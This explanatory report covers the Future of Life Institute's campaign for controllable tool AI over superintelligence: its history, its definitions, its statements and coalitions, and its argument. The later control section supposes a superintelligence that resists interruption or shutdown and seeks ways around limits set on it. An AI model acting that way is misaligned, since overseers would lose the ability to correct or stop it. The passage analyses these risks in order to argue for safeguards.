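# The Future of Life Institute's campaign for tool AI instead of superintelligence

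## What is the Future of Life Institute, and what does it mean by tool AI?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that campaigns to keep powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI), from causing large-scale harm. It is best known for an open letter of March 2023 that asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. FLI now asks governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, until the public supports building it and developers can show that it is safe. FLI promotes tool AI as the alternative, meaning AI that helps people do particular tasks while they stay in control and does not act in their place.

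### People and structure

Five people founded FLI in 2014. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry names them as Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist. They held a launch event at MIT that May. Volunteers coordinated by Krakovna ran FLI at first, according to its *About us* page.

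All five founders of the Future of Life Institute still sit on its board, according to its *Our people* page. Tegmark chairs the board, and Aguirre runs the organisation as president and CEO. In 2024 Tegmark was still president and Aguirre was executive director.

Kleinman's *Statement* (2026), a November press release from FLI's head of US policy, puts the full-time staff at more than 35, in the United States and Europe. The staff list has 38 names, 20 of whom work on policy. They include a chief state affairs officer, a litigation strategist, an organiser for outreach to trade unions, a lead on the security of computing hardware, and representatives for Britain, Korea and the Middle East. Another team includes a liaison to American religious groups. The press release also describes FLI as "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank". "Oldest" is doubtful, since the Machine Intelligence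 Research Institute began work under another name in 2000, and "think tank" leaves out the lobbying and coalition-building that much of the staff does.

The Future of Life Institute sorts its work into four areas:

- **Policy and research.** Staff lobby and advise governments in the United States, the European Union and the United Nations.
- **Communications.** FLI makes films, a podcast and teaching material. Its 2017 short film *Slaughterbots*, about weapons that choose their own targets, has had more than 100 million views by the institute's own count.
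- **Grantmaking.** In 2015 FLI set up what it describes as the first peer-reviewed grant programme for AI safety. A larger programme, worth $25 million over several years, followed in 2021.
- **Futures.** This team, which started in 2024, works on what a good outcome with advanced AI would look like.

FLI also held a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of norms for the field, which the state of California endorsed the next year. FLI had been asking states to forbid other technologies for years before it asked them to forbid superintelligence. According to its *Our history* page, it gathered support from 3,700 scientists from 100 countries for the UN treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons in 2017, and opened a campaign on autonomous weapons in 2020.

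FLI is a US tax-exempt charity, a 501(c)(3), with offices in California, Washington, Brussels and London. It is funded by an endowment from a single donation in 2021 and takes no money from AI companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. A sister organisation with the same mission, the Future of Life Foundation, starts new organisations. In the FAQs, FLI also denies any affiliation with effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, or with longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present choices.

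### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most mental work. The term is hard to define, and the fullest attempt by anyone at the institute is in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a long essay. Aguirre gives his own opinions in it but describes them as compatible with FLI's official position.

Aguirre objects to the common definition of AGI as "human-level AI" for two reasons. First, people's abilities vary enormously, so there is no single human level. Second, there are many kinds of ability, so a machine that matched people in some would be far ahead in others and behind in the rest. Companies have also written their own definitions. Leaked documents reportedly showed that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion.

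The essay replaces the single threshold with a ladder for general-purpose systems, meaning those that can do many kinds of task, including some that nobody trained them for:

- *Human-competitive* systems perform a broad range of tasks about as well as an ordinary person or a typical professional. In March 2025 Aguirre put models such as OpenAI's o1 here.
- *Expert-competitive* systems do most tasks at the level of a human expert, with real but limited independence. The nearest case at the time was OpenAI's o3 with extra software around it, and only in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences.
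- *Full AGI* does roughly all human intellectual work at or above the level of top experts, without help or supervision, and picks up new skills efficiently.
- *Superintelligence* outperforms the combined expertise of humanity in every domain.

Full AGI in this sense is a much higher standard than the everyday meaning of the term, and no person meets it. Aguirre suggests imagining the ten most competent people one knows of, such as chief executives, scientists and writers, combined into a single tireless worker who speaks 100 languages and costs less than the minimum wage. Superintelligence is harder to picture because, by definition, it does things that people cannot foresee. The essay proposes, as a bare minimum, a large number of such AGIs running at 100 times human speed and coordinating very well.

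The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not always distinguish full AGI from superintelligence. FLI's *Our Position on AI* (2024) treats "artificial superintelligence" and "superhuman AGI" as two names for general-purpose AI that is smarter than people. When FLI calls for a halt to superintelligence, it may well mean all systems starting at what Aguirre calls full AGI.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

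The ladder measures how capable a system is. It does not explain why FLI regards some very capable systems as welcome and others as a threat. For that Aguirre rereads the letters A-G-I as three separate properties, and gives a test for each:

- **Autonomy** is independence of action. A system is strong in it if it performs many-step tasks or takes complex actions in the real world without significant human oversight, *or if someone could easily make it do so*. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots pass. GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, does not.
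- **Generality** is breadth. A strong system has a wide scope, handles tasks that its makers did not specifically train it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 passes and a self-driving car does not.
- **Intelligence** is competence. A strong system matches human experts at the things it does best, and a general system has to do so across a broad range. OpenAI's o3 passes, GPT-4 and Apple's assistant Siri do not.

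The danger comes from combining all three in one system. Aguirre says that only humans currently combine them at a high level, and that this combination lets a person run a project or a company rather than just contribute to it. A machine with all three could therefore replace people entirely. It would also be hard to control, because it would competently pursue goals across many domains without anyone approving each step.

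Tool AI is any system outside that overlap. The least troubling systems have only one of the properties, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general), or AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go (intelligent). Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and Aguirre expects that managing them will take major efforts. Any tool can still be dangerous. The essay compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The chainsaw can take off a leg, but it is not inherently dangerous in the way the tiger is.

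A tool must also stay under "meaningful human control". It must be designed so that people are deeply involved in what it does and don't hand over the key decisions. To the extent that the system does act by itself, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a stated probability that a given failure will happen, with a reason to believe the number. Aircraft engineers already work this way. For AI, he hopes to rely on formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as that a person can always shut it down. In March 2025 he thought this was feasible only for quite short programs and simple properties.

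With that condition in place, tool AI can be more powerful than the word "tool" suggests. Several limited components, some AI and some ordinary software, could work together in ways that people can monitor. The combined system would be highly general and highly capable, even though no single component came close to AGI.

FLI's more recent language emphasizes purpose. According to the notes for *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a May 2026 episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Aguirre argues for "purpose-built AI tools under meaningful human control". This is easier to explain to a voter than three overlapping circles, but it is vaguer, because a company can declare almost any purpose for a general system.

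### Three test cases

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is tool AI under any interpretation of the term. It takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and predicts the three-dimensional shape the protein folds into. It is strong only in intelligence, since it cannot do any other job and takes no action. It is also small, with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Aguirre cautions, however, that an expert system for virology should probably face stricter scrutiny than its narrowness and passivity alone would suggest.

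A question-answering chatbot that runs on GPT-4 has only one of the properties, generality. One that runs on o3 or a later model also has intelligence, and it stays out of the danger zone only because it answers and then waits for the next question.

The autonomy test covers systems that someone could *easily make* autonomous, and the conversion takes only a wrapper: a program that passes the model's output to a web browser or a command line, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step. Hobbyists did this with GPT-4 in 2023, in a project called AutoGPT. Aguirre's arithmetic helps explain why such early agents disappointed. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time. At 97% per step it succeeds about half the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. So a better model in the same wrapper can go from useless to autonomous.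 A chatbot's autonomy depends heavily on its intelligence, although the scheme draws the two as separate circles.

Aguirre concedes in a footnote that pushing hard on any one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He mentions two possible remedies. Developers could train "myopic" models with a deliberately weak ability to plan, or they could build pure "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Both would withhold abilities that customers want.

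The coding agent is the hardest of the three to classify. Suppose it takes a request, works alone all day, and returns finished, tested software. It is autonomous, and if the software is as good as a professional's, it is also intelligent. Its classification then depends on whether it is general, and the essay supports both answers. Its table of AI types lists "advanced coding assistants" as tool AI, along with agents that are competent "but narrow and controllable". Yet its appendix on liability describes a narrow system as one designed and trained specifically for a fixed and quite limited scope. A coding agent normally runs on a general model that can also discuss medicine or contract law. Writing software is also hard to call a narrow task, since a system that can write and run any program can do much of what computers do.

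The agent does not easily meet the control condition. A person sets the task and inspects the result, but in between the agent chooses the design, picks the components and decides what to do when a test fails. The developer could limit the damage by locking the agent in an isolated environment and requiring human approval before anyone uses its code. A strict reader of Aguirre would still ask for the failure probability and the evidence behind it, and would place the agent in the overlap until its maker could supply them. A looser reader would consider it a good example of a tool. Even in the overlap, it would not be *full* AGI, which requires top human ability at nearly everything. When Aguirre wrote, autonomy still lagged behind the other two properties and companies had only begun to sell agents, but borderline agents like this one have since become ordinary products.

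### An older term

The phrase "tool AI" predates the campaign by more than a decade. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (May 2012), a critique of the group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His example was Google Maps, which finds the best route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the group, objected the following month in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"* that making such a planner safe would still be hard, because people could not reliably check its plans. The writer Gwern Branwen argued on economic grounds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that the owners of tools will keep turning them into agents, because a system that doesn't have to wait for a person is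 faster and cheaper, and it learns better when it can choose its own data and experiments.

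## How did the institute move from asking for a pause to asking for tools instead of superintelligence?

FLI first asked for a pause, not for tool AI or a ban. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". If they did not do so quickly, the letter said, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". The laboratories were to use the six months to agree on shared safety rules and make their existing systems more accurate and easier to understand.

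More than 30,000 people signed the letter, by the Future of Life Institute's count. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Elon Musk. The institute credits the letter with starting conversations about regulation around the world. But no laboratory paused, and Musk announced a new one, xAI, that July.

The request was hard to follow even for a company that wanted to. A laboratory that stopped alone would have fallen behind the others. Nobody outside OpenAI could say exactly what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the amount of computation used to train it. Within two years, ordinary commercial products were well past that threshold.

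That October, FLI tried a different sort of letter with the youth group Encode Justice, asking for three specific US policies rather than a halt. FLI's *Artificial Intelligence* page gives its subtitle as *On Addressing Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats*. Few people remember the letter, but FLI built its 2026 campaign on the same pairing of current harms and future dangers.

### From six months to fifteen years

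Anthony Aguirre published the first version of his essay in November 2023, as *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. He argued that people should choose not to build superhuman general-purpose AI at all, and that governments should enforce the choice with legal limits on computation. This went much further than the letter, which had asked for a six-month delay before the next generation of models. Aguirre already had an alternative, which FLI later summarised as "controllable narrow and general-purpose systems", but he had not yet made it the centre of his case.

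In May 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made the refusal official in *Our Position on AI*. It repeated its call for a pause on "frontier AI experiments", meaning the training of the most advanced models, and added "a moratorium on developing artificial superintelligence for at least 15 years". The pause would last until "adequate oversight, safety, and regulatory mechanisms" existed. After the 15 years, the moratorium would end only once developers could offer safety guarantees proportionate to the risk and the world had gone through "a meaningful participatory process of global deliberation and consent". FLI did not explain there why it chose 15 years.

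On the same page, FLI explains why it no longer expected companies to stop themselves, a reasonable view after 2023. Some companies had adopted "responsible scaling" policies, promising to hold a model back if tests reveal certain dangerous abilities. FLI objected that such a policy amounts to a voluntary pause under intense competitive pressure and takes effect only once the danger is already there.

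This page contains much of the later campaign in an early form. Two of its four headings are power concentration and human empowerment. FLI accused the companies of "power-seeking, not problem solving", meaning that they were building very general systems to replace people in as many sectors as possible. It wanted research on cures, clean energy and a tutor for every child. But it called this "human-empowering AI" and did not say which systems would qualify.

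### Something to build instead

Aguirre proposed an alternative in March 2025, when he rewrote the essay as *Keep the Future Human*. The new subtitle covers both what to shut out, "AGI and Superintelligence", and "What We Should Build Instead". He lowered the threshold for what to shut out from superhuman systems to the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence that he calls AGI. He also named the alternative tool AI and gave tests for distinguishing it from what he wanted to stop.

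The second change mattered more for the campaign. People who only want to stop a technology can be blamed for delaying new medicines. By proposing tool AI, FLI could argue that the medicines would still come, and that politicians could oppose superintelligence and still support AI. FLI promoted the essay heavily and ran a contest based on it, announcing the results in its newsletter around the end of the year.

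Another essay by Aguirre, *Control Inversion*, addresses people who want superintelligence because they expect it to give them an advantage over rivals. He answers in the subtitle that such systems "would absorb power, not grant it".

### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI launched its second big letter on 22 October 2025. (Its own pages carry other dates: one has 22 September 2025, and the press release bears the date 27 March 2026.) The Statement on Superintelligence is a single sentence. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments should keep in force until two conditions hold:

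1. Scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably".
2. The project has "strong public buy-in".

FLI gave up much of its 2024 position to get a text that almost anyone could sign. The new text drops the 15 years. It also drops the pause on frontier experiments, so a company could train ever larger models and still comply, as long as none of them was superintelligent. It replaces safety guarantees with a consensus among scientists, which is easier to grasp but leaves open who counts as a scientist and how many dissenters would be too many. It also replaces "global deliberation and consent" with public buy-in but doesn't specify which public, and an American majority would presumably not satisfy people in India.

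The ban would also cover less capable systems than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, FLI's press release for the launch, defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". On Aguirre's scale, that is closer to full AGI than to the highest level.

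FLI mentioned tools in the material accompanying the sentence, not in the sentence itself. Hardin writes that the signatories want "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems", and several of the people he quotes contrast such tools with superintelligence. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wants powerful tools that help cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

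The statement was notable mainly for its first signatories. They included the computer scientists Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped found modern AI. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other signatories included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, and the musician will.i.am. FLI also released a poll the same day.

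These people meant different things by signing. Bengio's comment is about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he allows that people may one day build it. The actor Stephen Fry sees "simply no need" to reach for it, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it "completely unnecessary". Russell softened the text the most, saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In the same press release, FLI's Max Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it". The sentence fits both readings, so someone who thinks scientists could meet the first condition in ten years and someone who thinks they never will can both sign it. They will disagree only if the conditions come close to being met.

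The number of signatures grew quickly. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 soon after the launch, and by the autumn of 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted 134,015, over four times the number for the 2023 letter. An open letter on long-term threats that FLI wrote in February 2024 with The Elders, a group of former world leaders, has 2,672. A large total is some indication of interest and reach, but it is weak evidence of what the public thinks because people choose whether to sign.

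### New Orleans

Three months later FLI set out to win over organisations as well as individuals. It invited about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans and kept the guest list secret until they arrived. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to trade unionists, and the guests included both Trump supporters and people who had once drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. This account comes from *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a report from The Verge excerpted by the Institute for Family Studies. The report puts the meeting in early January, but the document that came out of the meeting gives 26–28 January, which is more likely to be right.

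According to an account by Marianna Richardson, who directs communications for the G20 Interfaith Forum, Aguirre opened the discussions by saying that companies had stopped treating AI as a way to extend human abilities and were trying to build systems to replace them, which he called a "race to replace". He described the race to AGI as a race to replace human work, and the race to superintelligence as a race for power. He repeated the argument of *Control Inversion* and pointed out that models such as Anthropic's Claude could already write and improve their own code. He then asked the guests for a declaration by the end of the meeting.

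The participants worked through three questions: whether AI would concentrate wealth and power, whether it would erode human dignity, and how it would affect personal freedom and privacy. Aguirre discussed superintelligence in his opening speech, but none of the three questions was about it. According to Richardson, the participants talked about chatbots that imitate intimacy, despair among young men, the decline of manufacturing, and a "digital feudalism" in which a few platforms own everyone's data. Someone also brought up AlphaFold as an example of AI that benefits the public.

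FLI released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March. FLI wrote the preamble, which describes a fork in the road. Down one path, machines replace people "as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", then in most jobs, then in most decisions. Down the other, "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" add to what people can do. After the preamble come 33 principles under five headings:

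- **Keeping Humans in Charge.** People should be able to understand, guide and override AI systems, and to shut powerful ones down promptly. Developers must not design systems to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown.
- **Avoiding Concentration of Power.** This heading covers monopolies and government bailouts. It also says that decisions about how AI will transform work and civic life need democratic support.
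- **Protecting the Human Experience.** AI should not take the place of family, friends or congregations. Companies must not exploit children's emotional attachment to a chatbot, and they have to test chatbots for effects on suicidal thinking before release, much as drug makers test drugs.
- **Human Agency and Liberty.** AI systems must not become legal persons, and nobody should design one that would deserve to. People get rights over their personal data, including data that companies used for training.
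- **Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies.** Developers are liable for defects, and executives face criminal penalties in the worst cases. An AI that acts as a doctor, lawyer or therapist owes the same duties as a human one.

The prohibition on superintelligence is the third of the seven principles under the Declaration's first heading. It repeats the two conditions of the 2025 Statement with one small change. The Statement requires scientists to agree that the work *will* be done safely and controllably, while the Declaration requires them to agree only that it *can* be. Scientists might well agree that a safe method exists long before they agree that a particular company will use it. The change may be an accident of drafting, but a law that copied the Declaration's wording would be weaker than one that copied the Statement's.

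In other respects, the first heading goes further than the Statement. The rule against systems that autonomously improve themselves is unconditional and applies to systems well short of superintelligence. Highly autonomous systems would also need an independent review before anyone develops them, unless it is obvious that people could control them.

### Who signed it, and what they signed

Many of the people who endorsed the Declaration had also signed the Statement, including Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio, Russell and Moore. FLI gained the support of institutions, which have members, staff and lobbyists. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the main ones at the launch. The labour groups are the American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and SAG-AFTRA, the union of American screen actors. The religious groups are the Congress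 of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum. Parents RISE! and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, also signed, as did progressive groups including Public Citizen and Progressive Democrats of America.

The campaign also won support from people who had avoided joining warnings about superintelligence. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, endorsed the Declaration, although she has often criticised talk of machines wiping out humanity. The labour economist David Autor also endorsed it.

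The full list of endorsers on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* gets nearly all of its credibility from the dozen or two large organisations near the top. The hundreds of organisations listed also include a German network for research on extraterrestrial intelligence, a photography business and a river club in California, and some appear twice. More than a dozen of the individual endorsers work for FLI.

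Signatories did not commit to all 33 principles, but agreed only "with the spirit" of them. The Project Liberty Institute, which wants people to control their own data, praised the "animating vision" in a note attached to its signature, but said that some of the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". A union that signed because of the principles on jobs has not necessarily taken a position on superintelligence, so it would be wrong to count it as a supporter of the ban without asking.

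Ekō, an online campaigning group, promoted the Declaration to a wider public. It says on its sign-up page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), that it wants to make this "the largest public campaign on AI in history". Another version of the page, *Pro Human Declaration*, sets a target of one million names, which the people behind the Declaration will deliver to lawmakers and company executives. The tone is very different from that of Aguirre's essays. Both versions attack "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman", although Musk's signature had helped to publicise the first letter. Ekō also complains about surveillance, addicted children, "slop" and the cost of healthcare. Neither version uses the word "superintelligence", and the pledge on the second mentions only the five headings.

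It is hard to tell how the drive is going because the Future of Life Institute publishes a running total for the Statement but marks the one for the Declaration as hidden.

### A better path, a coalition and an assembly

FLI spent the rest of the spring explaining what the tools would be for. In March Emilia Javorsky, a physician who runs its Futures programme, published *AI vs. Cancer*, an essay on why AI companies' promises of a cure have not come true and how AI could help find one. In *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?*, the newsletter that introduced the new label to subscribers, FLI offered a $100 gift card for any meme about the essay that got 1,000 likes.

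The essay series *A Better Path for AI*, whose title echoes a phrase from the Declaration's preamble, followed in May. The titles of FLI's essays show the change in emphasis, from closing the gates in 2023 to keeping the future human in 2025 and finding a better path in 2026. FLI still calls for a ban, but it now puts the tools first.

FLI also helped start the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its five co-founders include Aguirre and Frank McCourt, the businessman behind Project Liberty. The chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, endorsed the Declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute. FLI sits on the steering committee with the Omidyar Network, the consultancy Ergo Impact, Project Liberty and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The members include establishment bodies such as the Atlantic Council and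 Aspen Digital.

The coalition has five streams of work: coordinating policy across states and countries, designing a "pro-human AI stack" (the layers of technology that an AI system runs on), bringing together middle powers outside the United States and China, testing campaign messages, and trying to create demand for better products. None of the five is about prohibiting superintelligence. Of everything FLI has joined, the coalition comes closest to a plan for building the alternative and is furthest from the 2023 letter, which asked for a pause.

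The Pro-Human Assembly was held in Washington on Tuesday, 15 September 2026. FLI organised the all-day event to get Congress to move faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs on AI* (2026). Several hundred people came. The weekend before, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had also called for slower development.

Curi (2026) listed the speakers the day before in *Scoop: Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*. The politicians were Senators Bernie Sanders and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee; Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus; and Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had just lost a congressional primary centred on AI safety. The other speakers included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic over safety fears; the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt; the Catholic archbishop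 of San Francisco; Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals; and Randi Weingarten, representing the teachers' union. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, came to ask for laws that protect children.

Sanders and Bannon, the main attraction, spoke one after the other. Sanders said that someone racing towards a cliff hits the brakes. Stan (2026) reported in *"Hit the brakes": Sanders and Bannon unite on AI* that he asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought Congress was too slow and wanted Trump to act by executive order or similar means. Instead of a treaty with China, he wanted the United States to "quarantine" its AI from the Chinese Communist Party and sell it no chips. Curi (2026) concluded in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C.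 summit* that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what those safeguards should be.

Sanders said he would introduce a bill with Casar the next week to ban the development of superintelligence, and Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the event, which FLI hosted. FLI had left a pause out of the Statement a year earlier, but the idea was now back in American politics.

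### Why jobs and children came first

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had raised the subject of jobs well before 2026. Its open letters include one from June 2015 in which economists and business leaders discuss what AI will do to the economy. In the 2023 pause letter, FLI asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". FLI later began to put jobs ahead of extinction. In 2024 it described superintelligence as an existential threat, through either permanent disempowerment or "literal extinction". The press release for the Statement lists economic displacement as the first danger and extinction as the last, after the word "even". The Declaration does not contain the word "extinction".

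FLI has a serious argument for treating AI companions and superintelligence together. In its 2024 position, FLI described a worst case in which superhuman AI deceives and displaces people, and a best case in which it obeys them but they still hand over their labour, their planning, much of their culture and probably most of their decisions. AI replaces people in both cases, so someone can oppose the project without believing that it will kill anyone. The Declaration's preamble applies the same idea to chatbots that take the place of a friend or counsellor today. On this view, those chatbots are an early stage of the process that superintelligence would continue.

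The change also had a practical purpose, which was to reach people already affected by AI. At the launch of the Declaration, Aguirre said that AI companies had already "harmed children and ruined lives", and called the movement "an immune response". Hardin said FLI wanted to move the argument beyond politicians and the technology industry, to the many Americans "already feeling AI's impact". Nobody is feeling the impact of superintelligence yet, so no one can testify about extinction the way a parent can tell a legislator about harm to their child. The two principles that did best in FLI's polling were human control and the protection of children.

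The wider message gave FLI allies it could not have had in 2023. A teachers' union, for example, has no obvious reason to care about the size of an AI model such as GPT-5. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on the harms of chatbots. A letter about training runs seems unlikely to have led to such a partnership.

The drawback is that "replacement" and "superintelligence" describe different machines. A self-driving car is tool AI by Aguirre's tests, but it replaces the driver. A company could pay out on every lawsuit over its companion apps, label all its chatbots, keep children off them, and still work towards superintelligence at full speed. Governments could ban superintelligence and still see ordinary software eliminate many office jobs. Laws on one subject would not address the other, though they may build support for laws that do, and FLI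 is evidently betting that they will.

Some supporters no longer make the distinction. Commenting on the Statement in 2025, Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI really needs to "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising, then said that this is what the companies *mean* by superintelligence. The line is effective, but it has very little to do with the definition in the press release that quotes it.

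FLI still talks about superintelligence, but its message now varies by audience. When world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations in September 2026, Aguirre responded with a statement about the "superintelligence race". Four days later Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next ones more capable. After the American midterm elections in November, Kleinman told voters that the companies could have developed tools that improve people's lives, but had instead sold "companions for children" and "replacement for workers", and forced data centres on communities that did not want them. He did not mention superintelligence. The complaint about data centres was new, and none of the 33 principles covers them.

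## What is the case for tools instead of superintelligence, and how well does it hold?

FLI's message changes with its audience, but one argument lies behind all of it. Aguirre made it in full in *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. Late that year he went further into the question of control in *Control Inversion*, whose subtitle begins *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create* and which recommends no policies at all. *A Better Path for AI*, the essay series of May 2026, is about how to get the alternative built. Together the three texts make an argument with seven steps:

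1. Companies are on course to build AI that acts independently and far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, perhaps soon.
2. People could not keep meaningful control of such a system.
3. A system that nobody controls takes power from its owners, whatever they hoped to gain from it.
4. A race to build superintelligence is therefore self-defeating even for the winner, and racing makes it more likely that people lose control.
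5. Tools under human control can deliver almost everything that people want from AI.
6. Anything that only superintelligence could deliver can wait until someone knows how to build it safely.
7. Governments can stop superintelligence without stopping the tools.

Someone could accept the claims about control and racing without being interested in tools. The campaign uses the claims about tools to argue that people would lose little under a ban.

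In 2025, Aguirre based his timeline partly on forecasters with good track records, who gave even odds of AGI within two to five years. They meant AGI "by some definition", which was usually much less capable than what he calls full AGI. *Control Inversion* tries to close this gap by arguing that AI would advance from AGI to superintelligence much faster than people assume, because even a modestly superhuman system would have several ways to improve itself. The rest of the argument does not depend on the date, though a ban would be less urgent if superintelligence were 30 years away.

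### Why people would lose control

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre says people have meaningful control of an AI system if they can understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. He considers this level of control over a superintelligence "essentially unattainable" and gives three reasons.

One argument is that control is adversarial. A system pursuing almost any goal will do better if nobody interrupts it, so it has a reason to resist interruption. People would then be in conflict with something faster and better at strategy than they are, and Aguirre expects that whatever restrictions they had placed on it would fail.

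Another argument for tools is that owners could lose control even of a system that wants exactly what they want. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of the company, so a year at the company feels like about a week and a night's sleep takes more than two weeks of the staff's time. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes how well-meaning staff then find ways to work around a boss who is almost never available, until the company runs itself. The executive is no longer in charge, even though nobody has rebelled. Clark called the analogy "quite persuasive", which is notable because he co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies in the race.

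The last reason is commercial. Companies under competitive pressure delegate more and more decisions to AI and don't spend the time that strong controls would take.

The slow executive illustrates well why people could not understand or override a superintelligence, since both take time, but it is less convincing about limits set in advance. An executive who cannot read every contract can still tell the bank beforehand not to lend the company any money, and the bank will enforce that at full speed. Under the law of requisite variety, a standard result in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances to correct. A person therefore could not steer everything a superintelligence does, but might still control one narrow thing about it, much as a thermostat controls the temperature of a room without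 tracking the air molecules. Unlike a room, however, a superintelligence might look for ways around the control.

Aguirre accepts that developers might in theory be able to build a controlled superintelligence, using formally verified systems whose abilities they expand gradually and with extreme care. He says this would require "a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices". So his claim is a prediction about what companies will build on their present course, and a reader who expects them to change course has less reason to accept it.

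Some researchers are working on parts of that route. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from five requirements for an agent that provably accepts correction. The agent must shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, not try to press it itself, ensure that any successor it builds also obeys shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. The requirement about successors looks the hardest to meet, because a system that can write software has many ways to build one. An idealised agent with a known goal is also very different from a trained neural network. Aguirre compares working out what a network is doing to trying to discern thoughts by looking inside a brain.

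*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses an economic model to argue that a superintelligence might hold back from gaining power. In the model, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips could switch on a second AI that specialises in gaining power. It leaves the second AI off because it would have the same trouble controlling that AI as people have controlling the first. The argument assumes that gaining power requires a separate system with different goals. An AI that could improve itself directly might not face this problem. Even if the AI did hold back, its developer could still build the next one.

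The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes OpenAI researchers, who admitted in 2023 that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". The researchers were explaining why they needed new research, so they presumably thought the problem was solvable. Still, their admission supports Aguirre's more modest point that companies are closer to building superintelligence than to controlling it.

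### Who ends up with the power

Companies and governments want superintelligence largely because they expect it to make them powerful. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that AI gives them power only to the extent that it works like a tool, and that it absorbs more power as it becomes more intelligent, general and above all autonomous. The example of the slow executive shows how this could happen even if the AI never disobeys. Each decision the executive hands over makes the company more effective and the executive less necessary. Eventually the executive can't check the company's work and can't run anything without it.

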